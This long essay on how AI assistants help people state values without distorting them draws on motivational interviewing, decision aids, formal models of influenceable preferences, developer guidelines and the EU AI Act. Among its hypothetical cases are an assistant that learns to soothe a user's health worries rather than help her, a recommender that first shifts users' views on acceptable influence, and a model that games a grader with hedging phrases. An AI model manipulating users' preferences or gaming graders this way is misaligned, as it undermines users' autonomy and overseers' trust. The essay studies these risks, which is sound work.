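Counselors have long had to draw people out without answering for them. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing for people who are ambivalent about changing a habit, such as heavy drinking. It relies on open questions and on reflective listening, in which the counselor states what the client seems to mean. If the nurse says, "I suppose the money would help," a simple reflection stays close to her words, such as "The extra pay would be useful." A complex reflection adds a guess, such as "You're worried about your debts." A complex reflection is close to a draft wording, but it is only a sentence long and she can correct it immediately.

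Counselors who use the method learn to slightly understate what a client says, because people tend to elaborate on a mild reflection and back away from an exaggerated one. AI drafts usually overstate, making people sound surer than they are. The method also includes a routine for teaching, in which the counselor asks what the client already knows, offers information with permission, and then asks what the client makes of it.

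In motivational interviewing, though, the counselor usually draws out reasons for change more than reasons against it. This is easier to defend when someone has come for help with drinking than when a nurse is choosing between two good jobs. Miller and Rollnick recommend exploring both sides evenly when the counselor shouldn't favor an outcome. Trials of the method mostly measure whether clients change their habits, so they provide little evidence about whether the method clarifies what people want.

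Patient decision aids in medicine are a closer parallel. These leaflets or websites explain the options for a condition such as early prostate cancer. Many include a values-clarification exercise, in which patients rate how much considerations such as living longer or avoiding incontinence matter to them. The facts come before the questions, as Saracay and colleagues recommend. Trials have generally found that after these exercises patients feel somewhat less torn, and slightly fewer choose a treatment that conflicts with their stated values.

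But the second benefit depends on the values that patients state, often during the exercise. If the list of considerations leads a man to give incontinence too much weight, and he then chooses the treatment that avoids it, his choice counts as a good match in the trial. Some exercises also calculate which option best fits the patient's ratings, which makes a match more likely even if the ratings are wrong.

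### How much of the answer the helper supplies

The main forms of help can be ranked by how much content they supply, from least to most:

| Form of help | What the helper supplies | What the person still does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | A topic | Recalls what matters and finds words for it | She omits what seems obvious, slips her mind or is unfamiliar |
| Probing case | A situation with selected details | Judges it | The details sway her, or her reasons stay unclear |
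| Several contrasting formulations | Wordings and a range of views | Compares them, and chooses or rejects them all | Her view is missing, or the middle one looks normal |
| Single draft | A view, its reasons and its tone | Approves or edits it | She approves something firmer than she believes |

The ranking is only a rough guide to risk. Three formulations that all have the nurse staying on the ward give her little more choice than a single draft. Explanations have no fixed place in the ranking, because the assistant can provide facts before any of the four. A reflection can be almost as neutral as an open question or almost as full as a draft.

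Researchers have directly compared only parts of this range. Li and colleagues compared open questions with probing cases, and neither was better on every task. In the email task, only the cases improved predictions significantly over asking nothing. The autocomplete experiments compared suggestions with a list of arguments but did not include a group that answered questions. Contrasting formulations have the least evidence behind them. The closest evidence comes from surveys such as New York's, where people chose between policy ideas rather than between statements of their own views.

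No study seems to have randomly assigned undecided people among the four forms of help and then checked, weeks later, which preferences they had kept and were glad to have acted on. Without such a trial, the best reason to begin with an open question is that once the nurse has read a draft, she can no longer give the answer she would have given without it. If she answers the question first, she can still read a draft afterward.

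## Which version of a preference counts when the tests disagree

If the nurse answers an open question and then reads a draft, the assistant has two statements from her, and they may conflict. The five tests should help it choose between them, but they can conflict too, as they do in these four cases:

- **The convert.** A man who has never been religious talks about faith with a devout friend most evenings for a year, then joins the friend's church. Five years later he still belongs to it.
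- **The smoker.** The woman who smokes a pack a day tells an assistant that she wants to quit, then lights a cigarette an hour later. She had bought nicotine patches the year before, without telling anyone.
- **The draft.** The nurse accepts "I want to stay close to patients" because it sounds good. A month later she has taken the ward job and still says it.
- **The crisis.** On the night after a heart attack, a woman says that nothing matters more to her than making peace with her brother, whom she hasn't called in ten years. Back at home she doesn't call him, and says that she had been frightened.

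| | Endorsed on reflection? | Stable? | Fits behavior? | Free of bypassed reasoning? | Independent of the helper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | Yes, by the man he is now | Yes | Only since he converted | Partly | Probably not |
| Smoker | Yes | It fades each evening and returns | No, apart from the patches | Yes | Yes |
| Draft | Yes | Yes | Since she accepted it | Not when she accepted it | No |
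| Crisis | That night, but not later | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

The convert's friend offered arguments, but also company at a lonely time, and a friend of another faith might have led him to a different church. His younger self would probably have been dismayed by the conversion. It should still count, because he had a year to argue back, kept seeing people who disagreed, and could have ended the talks at any time. His faith depended on whom he met, as most people's does. If the friend had cut him off from everyone else, the convert's approval of the change would be much weaker evidence that it should count.

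The smoker's wish should count too. Her smoking is the main evidence against it, and addiction explains that.

The draft does about as well as the conversion on the first three tests. But the nurse may approve of the sentence, repeat it and act on it for the same reason, that she once accepted it, so these results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, does not label a changed view as distorted if the user has thoughtfully integrated it and feels that it authentically represents their values. The nurse may feel that way by now, but people in the choice-blindness experiments also defended answers they had never given. Her sentence should count fully once she can support it with reasons about the jobs.

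The wish about the brother is the hardest to judge. Fear may have narrowed the woman's attention, or it may have overcome the pride that had kept her silent. What she says when she is calm may not be the only thing to trust. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Nobody should call the brother on her behalf, but a helper who heard the wish could reasonably mention it to her again.

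Ranking preferences by the number of tests they pass would put the nurse's sentence above this wish, even though an assistant wrote the sentence and nobody prompted the wish. Passing a test is little reason to count a preference if the suspected influence could have caused it to pass.

### A standard that the assistant can change

An assistant that respects a person's preferences has to decide which to follow when they change. Keswani and colleagues ask, about their kidney study, whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both, or neither.

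The problem is worse when the assistant can influence the later preference. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. If training had rewarded the assistant for her eventual satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content, but when she made the first request she might have been horrified by that outcome.

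Common training methods leave this out. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains, they optimize for a snapshot of preferences that stays fixed while the user changes. Carroll and colleagues replace the single scoring rule with a family of rules, $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If $s_t$ is the state of the outside world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action, the next step follows from all three:

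$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An action therefore earns a score and can also change the rule for scoring whatever comes next.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his original outlook. Each outlook gives each action a score:

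| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist's outlook | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times, and either shows him the theories every time or never does:

| Outlook that sets the scores | Never show | Always show | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one he starts with | 30 | −300 | Never show |
| The one he ends with | 30 | 300 | Always show |
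| The one he has at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always show |

If Bob's final outlook sets the scores, influencing him gives a higher total than not influencing him after a single step (100 against 10). If he scores each step as he goes, that takes three steps, because after two the totals are 0 and 20. Carroll and colleagues compare scoring by the final outlook to ordinary training on human ratings, where people judge an answer after it has had a chance to sway them.

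Relying on the earlier preference can also go wrong. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant following this standard would have reason to keep him one, and even to win him back if he drifted away. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his present ambition would push him into years of unhappiness.

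### Giving every preference a veto

A cautious alternative is to consult every preference the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call a plan unambiguously desirable if all of these preferences rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\text{plan}) \ge EU_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score under preference $\theta$. From the plans that pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved under any preference without becoming worse under another.

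In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Each time the system shows him the theories, it forgoes 10 points and incurs −100 by his original outlook, so any plan that includes them fails. Doing nothing passes automatically because it can't score lower than itself. It is not a compromise between the two outlooks, since it scores −300 by the conspiracy theorist's. It is the only option left because any single preference can rule out a plan, and the more states of mind a person could reach, the more preferences there are that can do so.

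The rule permits some influence. The assistant could correct a wrong salary figure if the nurse would welcome the correction whether she cared more about pay or about patients. But the rule covers everything that follows from an action. The assistant might truthfully mention the two days a week on the ward, and this might lead her to take the management post. The remark would then break the rule if, judged by her concern for patients, the post was worse than the job she would otherwise have taken.

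An AI system can fail by doing nothing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems must not cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, including these, and found that each either allows influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical.

They also argue that the scores alone may not determine what the system should do. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once nudged, she has more energy and is glad of it. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so no formula that uses only these scores can treat the two cases differently, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues grant that it would help to include in the model whatever makes the cases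 different, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer, but they doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in practice.

### Limits on how an assistant may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran object that if an assistant can always satisfy a rule by doing nothing, the rule will often recommend doing nothing, although assistants inevitably influence people. They propose that the assistant try to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate that, within limits on how it may change her. The proposal doesn't pick one version of a preference as the one that counts. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments such as a person's identity, and abstract values.

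The limit on **coherence** caps the conflict between these layers:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

$D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how strongly the layers favor different actions in the situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ can give less weight to conflict further in the future. Suppose the smoker would smoke tonight with a probability of 90% if she acted only on her craving, and 10% if she acted only on her commitment to quitting. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, is then 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. An assistant could reduce it to zero either by helping her quit or by talking her out of wanting to quit.

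The limit on **endorsement** is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $\tau$ is everything that happened and $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied the person is with it at the end, when her preferences are $\theta_T$. Beth, whom the brainwashers gave new values, would be perfectly satisfied.

The limit on the **amount of influence** should catch her case. It compares the preferences we would expect with the assistant, under its policy $\pi$, with those we would expect under a baseline $\pi_0$:

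$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

$B$ is a total budget. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps how far someone may be from the baseline at any moment, however gradually she got there. The budget also has the odd effect of penalizing a lasting clarification more heavily than a brief distortion. Suppose the nurse's preference for the ward would have stayed at 4 out of 10 without the assistant. If flattery raises it to 7 for one day, that uses 3 points of the budget. If a discovery about herself raises it to 7 for thirty days, that uses 90.

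The limit on **factual accuracy** requires that errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences do not grow, on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is a belief and $\mathcal{E}$ is its error. Suppose the nurse is 90% sure that managers spend no time on the ward, when in fact they do. Her error by the Brier score (the squared gap between her probability and the truth) is 0.9², or 0.81. After the assistant tells her about the two days, she might lower her probability to 10%, which reduces the error to 0.01. But an assistant that never mentioned the two days would also satisfy this limit, because her error would stay at 0.81. Kanwal and Tran apply the limit only to facts, not to moral disagreements.

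Kanwal and Tran add that when the assistant's estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, it should focus less on satisfying them and more on preserving her ability to shape her own future, including her freedom to change her mind. Under this rule, the assistant shouldn't turn down the management post on the nurse's behalf just because she accepted its draft. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for the rule, but they mention existing measures of how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next.

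Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and leave open how to separate the layers, how to measure the distances, how much conflict or influence to tolerate, and which baseline to use. The baseline alone can decide a case. The friend changed the convert enormously compared with a year without any talk of religion, but perhaps hardly at all compared with a year of talks with a typical member of the same church. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because helpful influence then counts as a departure from the norm.

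### Asking people which changes they accept

One way to set such limits is to ask the person. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own preferences (meta-preferences) from preferences about how one's preferences form (preference-change preferences). The convert might have been willing to let a friend's arguments, but not hypnosis, change his religion. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such views directly. In it, Bob can score each action but can't separately say that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist.

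Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose that recommenders ask people for consent to changes in their preferences. A recommender that could predict how a film would change someone's preferences could ask them before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also tell them what it thinks they like, and treat a preference they disown as an anomaly. Ashton and Franklin don't want to block all influence, because people welcome some of it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, and a system that protected his current taste would leave him stuck with it.

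This would separate Diana from Bob if she had asked for nudges and he had refused conspiracy theories. It would be harder to apply to a conversation, because an assistant can rarely predict how twenty minutes of questions will change someone. Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak meta-preference (a view about one's own preferences) shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, such as the nurse's wish for regular hours.

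### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences can serve as an assistant's target at all. When someone changes her mind because she has learned something, the assistant can go by the better-informed preference. But values also change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, and then neither version is better informed. The convert may be an example. Averaging his preferences from before and after his conversion would require weights that nobody knows how to choose, and it would treat him as a series of separate moments rather than as one person.

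One proposal is that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to negotiate. When a choice is hard, a good assistant helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It lets her values change in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) develops the idea and holds that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences.

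This approach would let an assistant give the nurse accurate facts and avoid flattering her without first deciding which of her two statements is the real one. But the assistant would still have to decide which statement to use when she asks for help with her reply, and the phrase "acceptable ways" leaves open which changes are acceptable.

### When views about change can be shaped

Ashton and Franklin raise an objection to their own proposal. A recommender that needs a user's consent could first influence her views about which changes are acceptable, and then change her preferences with her permission. For instance, before soothing Alice's worries, her assistant might persuade her that there is nothing wrong with letting an AI do so.

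They reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though they can still change. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, while a chronic illness might change even that. They admit that nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift meta-preferences. An assistant that talks with someone every day for a year has far more opportunity to shift them than a restaurant does.

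Another reply is to ask people before the influence begins and hold the assistant to their answers. That would protect Alice, but it could trap people in their earlier views. If the convert had said at twenty that nobody should ever talk him into religion, a helper that obeyed him would have had to refuse the conversations he later valued most.

A developer could instead set the limits, as Kanwal and Tran's account allows, or society could, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer. An assistant couldn't then loosen the limits by persuading a single user. But people who want to change a great deal would run into limits they hadn't chosen. Assistants that talk with millions of people might also gradually change what the public finds acceptable, although others would be more likely to notice that than a change made in a private conversation.

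None of these replies provides a final standard that nothing can influence, but they do suggest treating new restrictions differently from new permissions. If the nurse tells the assistant in January not to flatter her, it can obey at once, because little is lost if she later changes her mind. If she says in December, after a year of daily conversations, that she no longer minds flattery, the assistant may have helped change her mind. It should wait until she has talked the matter over with someone else before acting on the permission.

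## How an assistant could meet the tests in practice

Developers already set some limits of this kind on how their assistants treat users, and European law adds another. These rules cover manipulation at length but hardly address helping someone put a value into words.

### What developers ask of their assistants

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used to train its assistant Claude, comes closest to the tests. Anthropic accepts users relying on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection," and defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. One warning sign is that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or would expect the person to be upset on finding out. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, partly because one system that talks to so many people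 could make their views more alike.

The disclosure check would catch an assistant that hid the two days a week on the ward to keep the nurse from taking the management post. It would be less useful against an accidental use of the phrase "walking away from," because it applies to influence Claude is attempting.

Claude's honesty rules probably don't cover a letter it drafts in the nurse's voice. The rules forbid Claude to express more confidence than it has or to mislead by selective emphasis, but they apply only to its own sincere statements, and persuasive essays are exempt. The sentence "I am committed to bedside care" could therefore overstate her certainty without breaking them. Anthropic's guidance on helpfulness offers some protection, since someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about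 what users "really" want, and to ask when a request is ambiguous. But it gives no procedure for checking a stated value later, comparing it with what the person has done, or recording who supplied the wording.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In a February 2025 summary, OpenAI said that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "Assume an objective point of view" among that version's user-level rules, which are defaults that users can change. In March 2026, OpenAI said it wants models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users, and not to choose among those instructions by their own view of what is good for society.

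That protects the nurse from an assistant that would override their judgment, but it works less well when the assistant has helped form the instruction it follows. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false premises, which would matter if the nurse believed that managers never see patients. None of the main changes OpenAI lists concerns values that an assistant has helped someone state.

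### What the EU AI Act bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The nurse's draft would almost certainly be legal, because nobody set out to manipulate her and taking a ward job is hardly a significant harm.

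In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticized an earlier draft of the Act for protecting behavior but not preferences. The draft's wording on this point was close to the final text. They argue that behavior and preferences influence each other, so a system could change what people want now and what they do much later without breaking the rule. For example, an assistant might teach the nurse over a year to care about status, and this would not affect any decision until a job offer arrived. They propose extending the ban to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

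The gap is real, but their amendment would be hard to enforce. A change of preference may not leave the evidence that a decision does, and a court would have to tell distortion from ordinary persuasion. Because the amendment keeps the word "purposefully," it would also miss unintended influence. Their suggested standard for an informed decision is easier to apply. It requires, among other things, that the person understand how the AI influenced the decision. An assistant could help the nurse understand its influence by showing which words it wrote.

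### Value judgments in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* gives the best available figures on how often users hand their value judgments to an assistant. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted a value judgment as distorted if it was not authentic to the person's values. In Anthropic's example, someone thinking of quitting a job starts to weigh titles or pay above the creative fulfillment they actually value.

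A transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, which arises when a user delegates moral judgments to the AI. A doctor has similar potential to mislead a patient, whether or not the doctor ever does. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest:

| Potential for distortion | What the user does | How often |
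|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person") | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment ("I only trust your ethical guidance") | About 1 in 2,100 |

If people had 100 million conversations with the AI a day, a round number the researchers use for illustration, about 48,000 of them would be severe cases. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict and rarely objected to it. Most often the AI judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic."

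The researchers found no conversation in their sample of 1.5 million in which a user had visibly adopted a distorted value judgment. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because they could detect it only if the user showed signs of it, such as regret, in the same conversation. The result suggests that visible cases occur in fewer than about 1 in 500,000 conversations. If only one affected user in a hundred showed such signs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 5,000.

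The nurse's conversation would probably have counted as harmless. She never asked the assistant to tell her what was right, and the "no potential" rating covers conversations in which an AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. The study therefore provides much more evidence about people who ask for a verdict than about people whose values shift while they think they are only getting help with wording.

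The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having actually made a distorted value judgment, but low ratings were to be expected there because those signs often included regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favorably.

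### A session with the nurse

Suppose the hospital wants an answer by Friday, and on Monday the nurse asks the assistant to help her decide and reply. The assistant first asks her to write a few lines about what she wants and how sure she is. She writes, "Pay matters most, I'm behind on my loans. I'd miss the ward though. 60/40 for management." The assistant saves this exactly as she wrote it.

It then reads the hospital's job description, describes a realistic week in each job and asks which she would rather have. It repeats the question, changing one detail each time. She picks the management week when it includes the two ward days but turns it down when those days disappear in busy months, even at a higher salary. The assistant sets two of her answers aside for later.

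Only now does it offer wordings, in random order and equally firm:

- "I want to stay on the ward, and the extra pay doesn't change that."
- "I want the management post for the money, even if I see fewer patients."
- "I want the management post if the ward days are protected, and otherwise I'd stay."

The assistant asks her what is wrong with each option and whether she would rather write her own. She takes the last one but changes "I want" to "I'd probably take." Because people tend to treat a middle option as the normal one, the assistant checks her sentence against the two answers it had set aside and finds that the sentence fits both.

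The assistant also records where the words came from. "Loans," "miss the ward" and "probably" were hers, and "protected" was the assistant's. She may not remember this. Rahman and colleagues found that the advice people wrote after talking with a chatbot kept words and ideas from their own conversation.

On Thursday, before looking at the record, she again writes down what she wants and applies it to a new offer of three ward days a week for half the raise. "I'd do it," she writes. "I don't want to run a ward I never set foot on." Nobody had suggested that sentence to her. She might also be surer than she was on Monday, but that would prove little. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence moved toward an AI adviser's and stayed there when they later decided alone.

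The assistant then shows her both days' statements and the record, and asks which she stands by. Finally, they look at her rota. She has swapped out of eleven administrative shifts, but she points out that weekend ward shifts pay extra, so she may just have needed the money. Seven of the swaps were for weekday shifts at her usual rate, so extra pay can't explain them. In her email to the hospital, she asks whether her contract can guarantee the two ward days.

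| Step | Test it serves | What it costs | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words first | Helper-independence | A few minutes, and some people can't start from a blank page | Not enough alone: most writers who did this still preferred the AI's paragraph |
| Cases before wordings | Agreement with behavior, using imagined choices | About ten minutes, and the assistant picks the details | Experiments on predicting people's judgments, with mixed results |
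| Contrasting wordings | Helper-independence, absence of bypassed reasoning | About five minutes, and a compromise may look like the sensible answer | Surveys that offer people a list of options |
| Record of whose words | Reflective endorsement, absence of bypassed reasoning | Little time, but the assistant stores private text | Choice-blindness experiments, which show how easily people lose track |
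| Restatement without help | Helper-independence, stability | A few minutes on another day | Researchers use unaided tasks to measure influence |
| Later check | Reflective endorsement, stability | A delay that the hospital may not allow | Some influence fades within days, but not all of it |
| Past choices | Agreement with behavior | Access to her rota, and time to discuss other explanations | Studies of how well attitudes match behavior |

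The sequence as a whole is a proposal. Using cases has the most direct evidence, because researchers have compared cases with other ways of asking. The argument for the record is inferred from experiments in which researchers deceived people about their own answers. *Who's in Charge?* mentions periodic check-ins with users only as an idea for future work.

Developers could already build much of this. Rahman and colleagues describe one system, ExtendAI, that comments on reasons users have written themselves, and another, Reflecti-Mate, that asks questions about personal decisions without giving directive advice. But leaving the conclusion to the nurse is not enough, as their experiment showed, so developers should be most reluctant to cut Thursday's steps.

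### Acting on an uncertain preference

Suppose the nurse never comes back on Thursday. The assistant has a sentence that she approved on Monday and no later evidence about it. How far it should rely on the sentence depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the sentence reflects what she wants, $G$ the gain from acting on it if it does, and $L$ the loss if it doesn't, both compared with waiting. Acting is better than waiting when

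$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking up which other hospitals guarantee ward days would save her an hour if she cares about them and waste five minutes if she doesn't. The assistant should do it if $p$ is above 8%. Declining the management post for her might save ten minutes if that is what she wants, but lose her the equivalent of a hundred hours if it isn't. Then $p$ would have to be above 99.8%. Since asking her takes a minute, the assistant should ask first.

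The assistant can use an uncertain value freely for reversible help, such as finding courses or drafting questions for the hospital. It should ask again before a large decision, including any message that other people will rely on. An open question like "What do you want to tell them?" is better than "Do you still want the ward days protected?", which invites a yes.

An assistant that saves the value to **memory** should record it as provisional. The entry might read, "On Monday she said she'd probably take the post if it kept its ward days. 'Protected' was the assistant's word. She hasn't confirmed this since." The assistant shouldn't bring this up in unrelated conversations, because repetition could make the preference look more settled than it is. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that assistants that remember a user's values could make distortion less likely. That seems right if the memory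 is accurate, but a confident entry based on a draft the user accepted would make distortion more likely.

Developers should be most careful about training data. The nurse can correct a wrong entry in her profile, but she can't easily remove its influence from a model trained on it, and other people will use that model. If the assistant helped produce her statement, training on it would also teach the next model to treat the assistant's influence as a user's wish. Anthropic notes that pressing thumbs up or down on Claude.ai shares the whole conversation with the company, and people often do this soon after the assistant has influenced them.

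If developers left every uncertain value out of the training data, models would learn mainly from people who are sure of their values. With permission, developers could instead compare what undecided people wrote before and after a session. This would measure how far the assistant moves people, without training it to reproduce either answer.

### Burden, condescension and commercial pressure

The session would take the nurse perhaps forty minutes over four days, while a draft takes seconds. Few requests deserve that much effort, but a job she may hold for years probably does. The burden would still be unequal, because the hospital cleaner who works nights has less time for exercises than most people. A long procedure can also tire people into giving simpler answers, which may have happened in the kidney study. When time is short, the assistant can ask the person for one sentence before drafting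 and then show it next to the draft, which takes about a minute.

Someone who asks for a draft may know exactly what she wants, and making her complete exercises first would treat her like a pupil. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, so the assistant should write the draft. It can base the draft on what she has said, keep hedges such as her "probably," and ask a single question if she hasn't said which job she wants. If she tells it to stop asking, it should stop.

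Attempts to protect users' judgment can easily become condescending. In one test for *Who's in Charge?*, an AI grader labeled answers to users who had deferred to the assistant. When a user had handed over a value judgment, the grader labeled a direct answer disempowering, but not a refusal or a reply that turned the user back to their own values. Refusing or redirecting may suit someone who defers to the AI on everything, but it would frustrate a nurse who just wants an opinion on two jobs. The grader also sometimes gave identical advice different labels because one version added something like "but you know best." A developer who used this grader in training might get an assistant that adds such phrases without otherwise changing its answers.

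Commercial pressure is the most serious objection, because users approve of much of what the session is meant to prevent, including verdicts on their values and drafts that overstate their views. Training on approval may not make this much worse by itself, but it may not fix it either. In the same test, researchers designed 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers and used a reward model to choose among 32 answers to each. Choosing the highest-scoring answers left the share of disempowering ones about the same.

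Users' immediate approval also doesn't reflect everything they want. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate how acceptable various effects of AI would be, from 0 to 100. On average, they rated making their writing clearer at 80.8 and making their political views seem more extreme at 35.0. A developer could take such preferences into account by offering a setting that keeps the user's own degree of certainty, and by asking for ratings weeks later as well as immediately. But later ratings would not identify people who are content with a value the assistant gave them, so the developer would also have to compare users' unaided statements with those of people who had a different helper or none. That comparison costs money and might show that a popular product distorts what its users want. Neither Article 5 nor the developers' own published principles clearly require anyone to check for such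 distortion.
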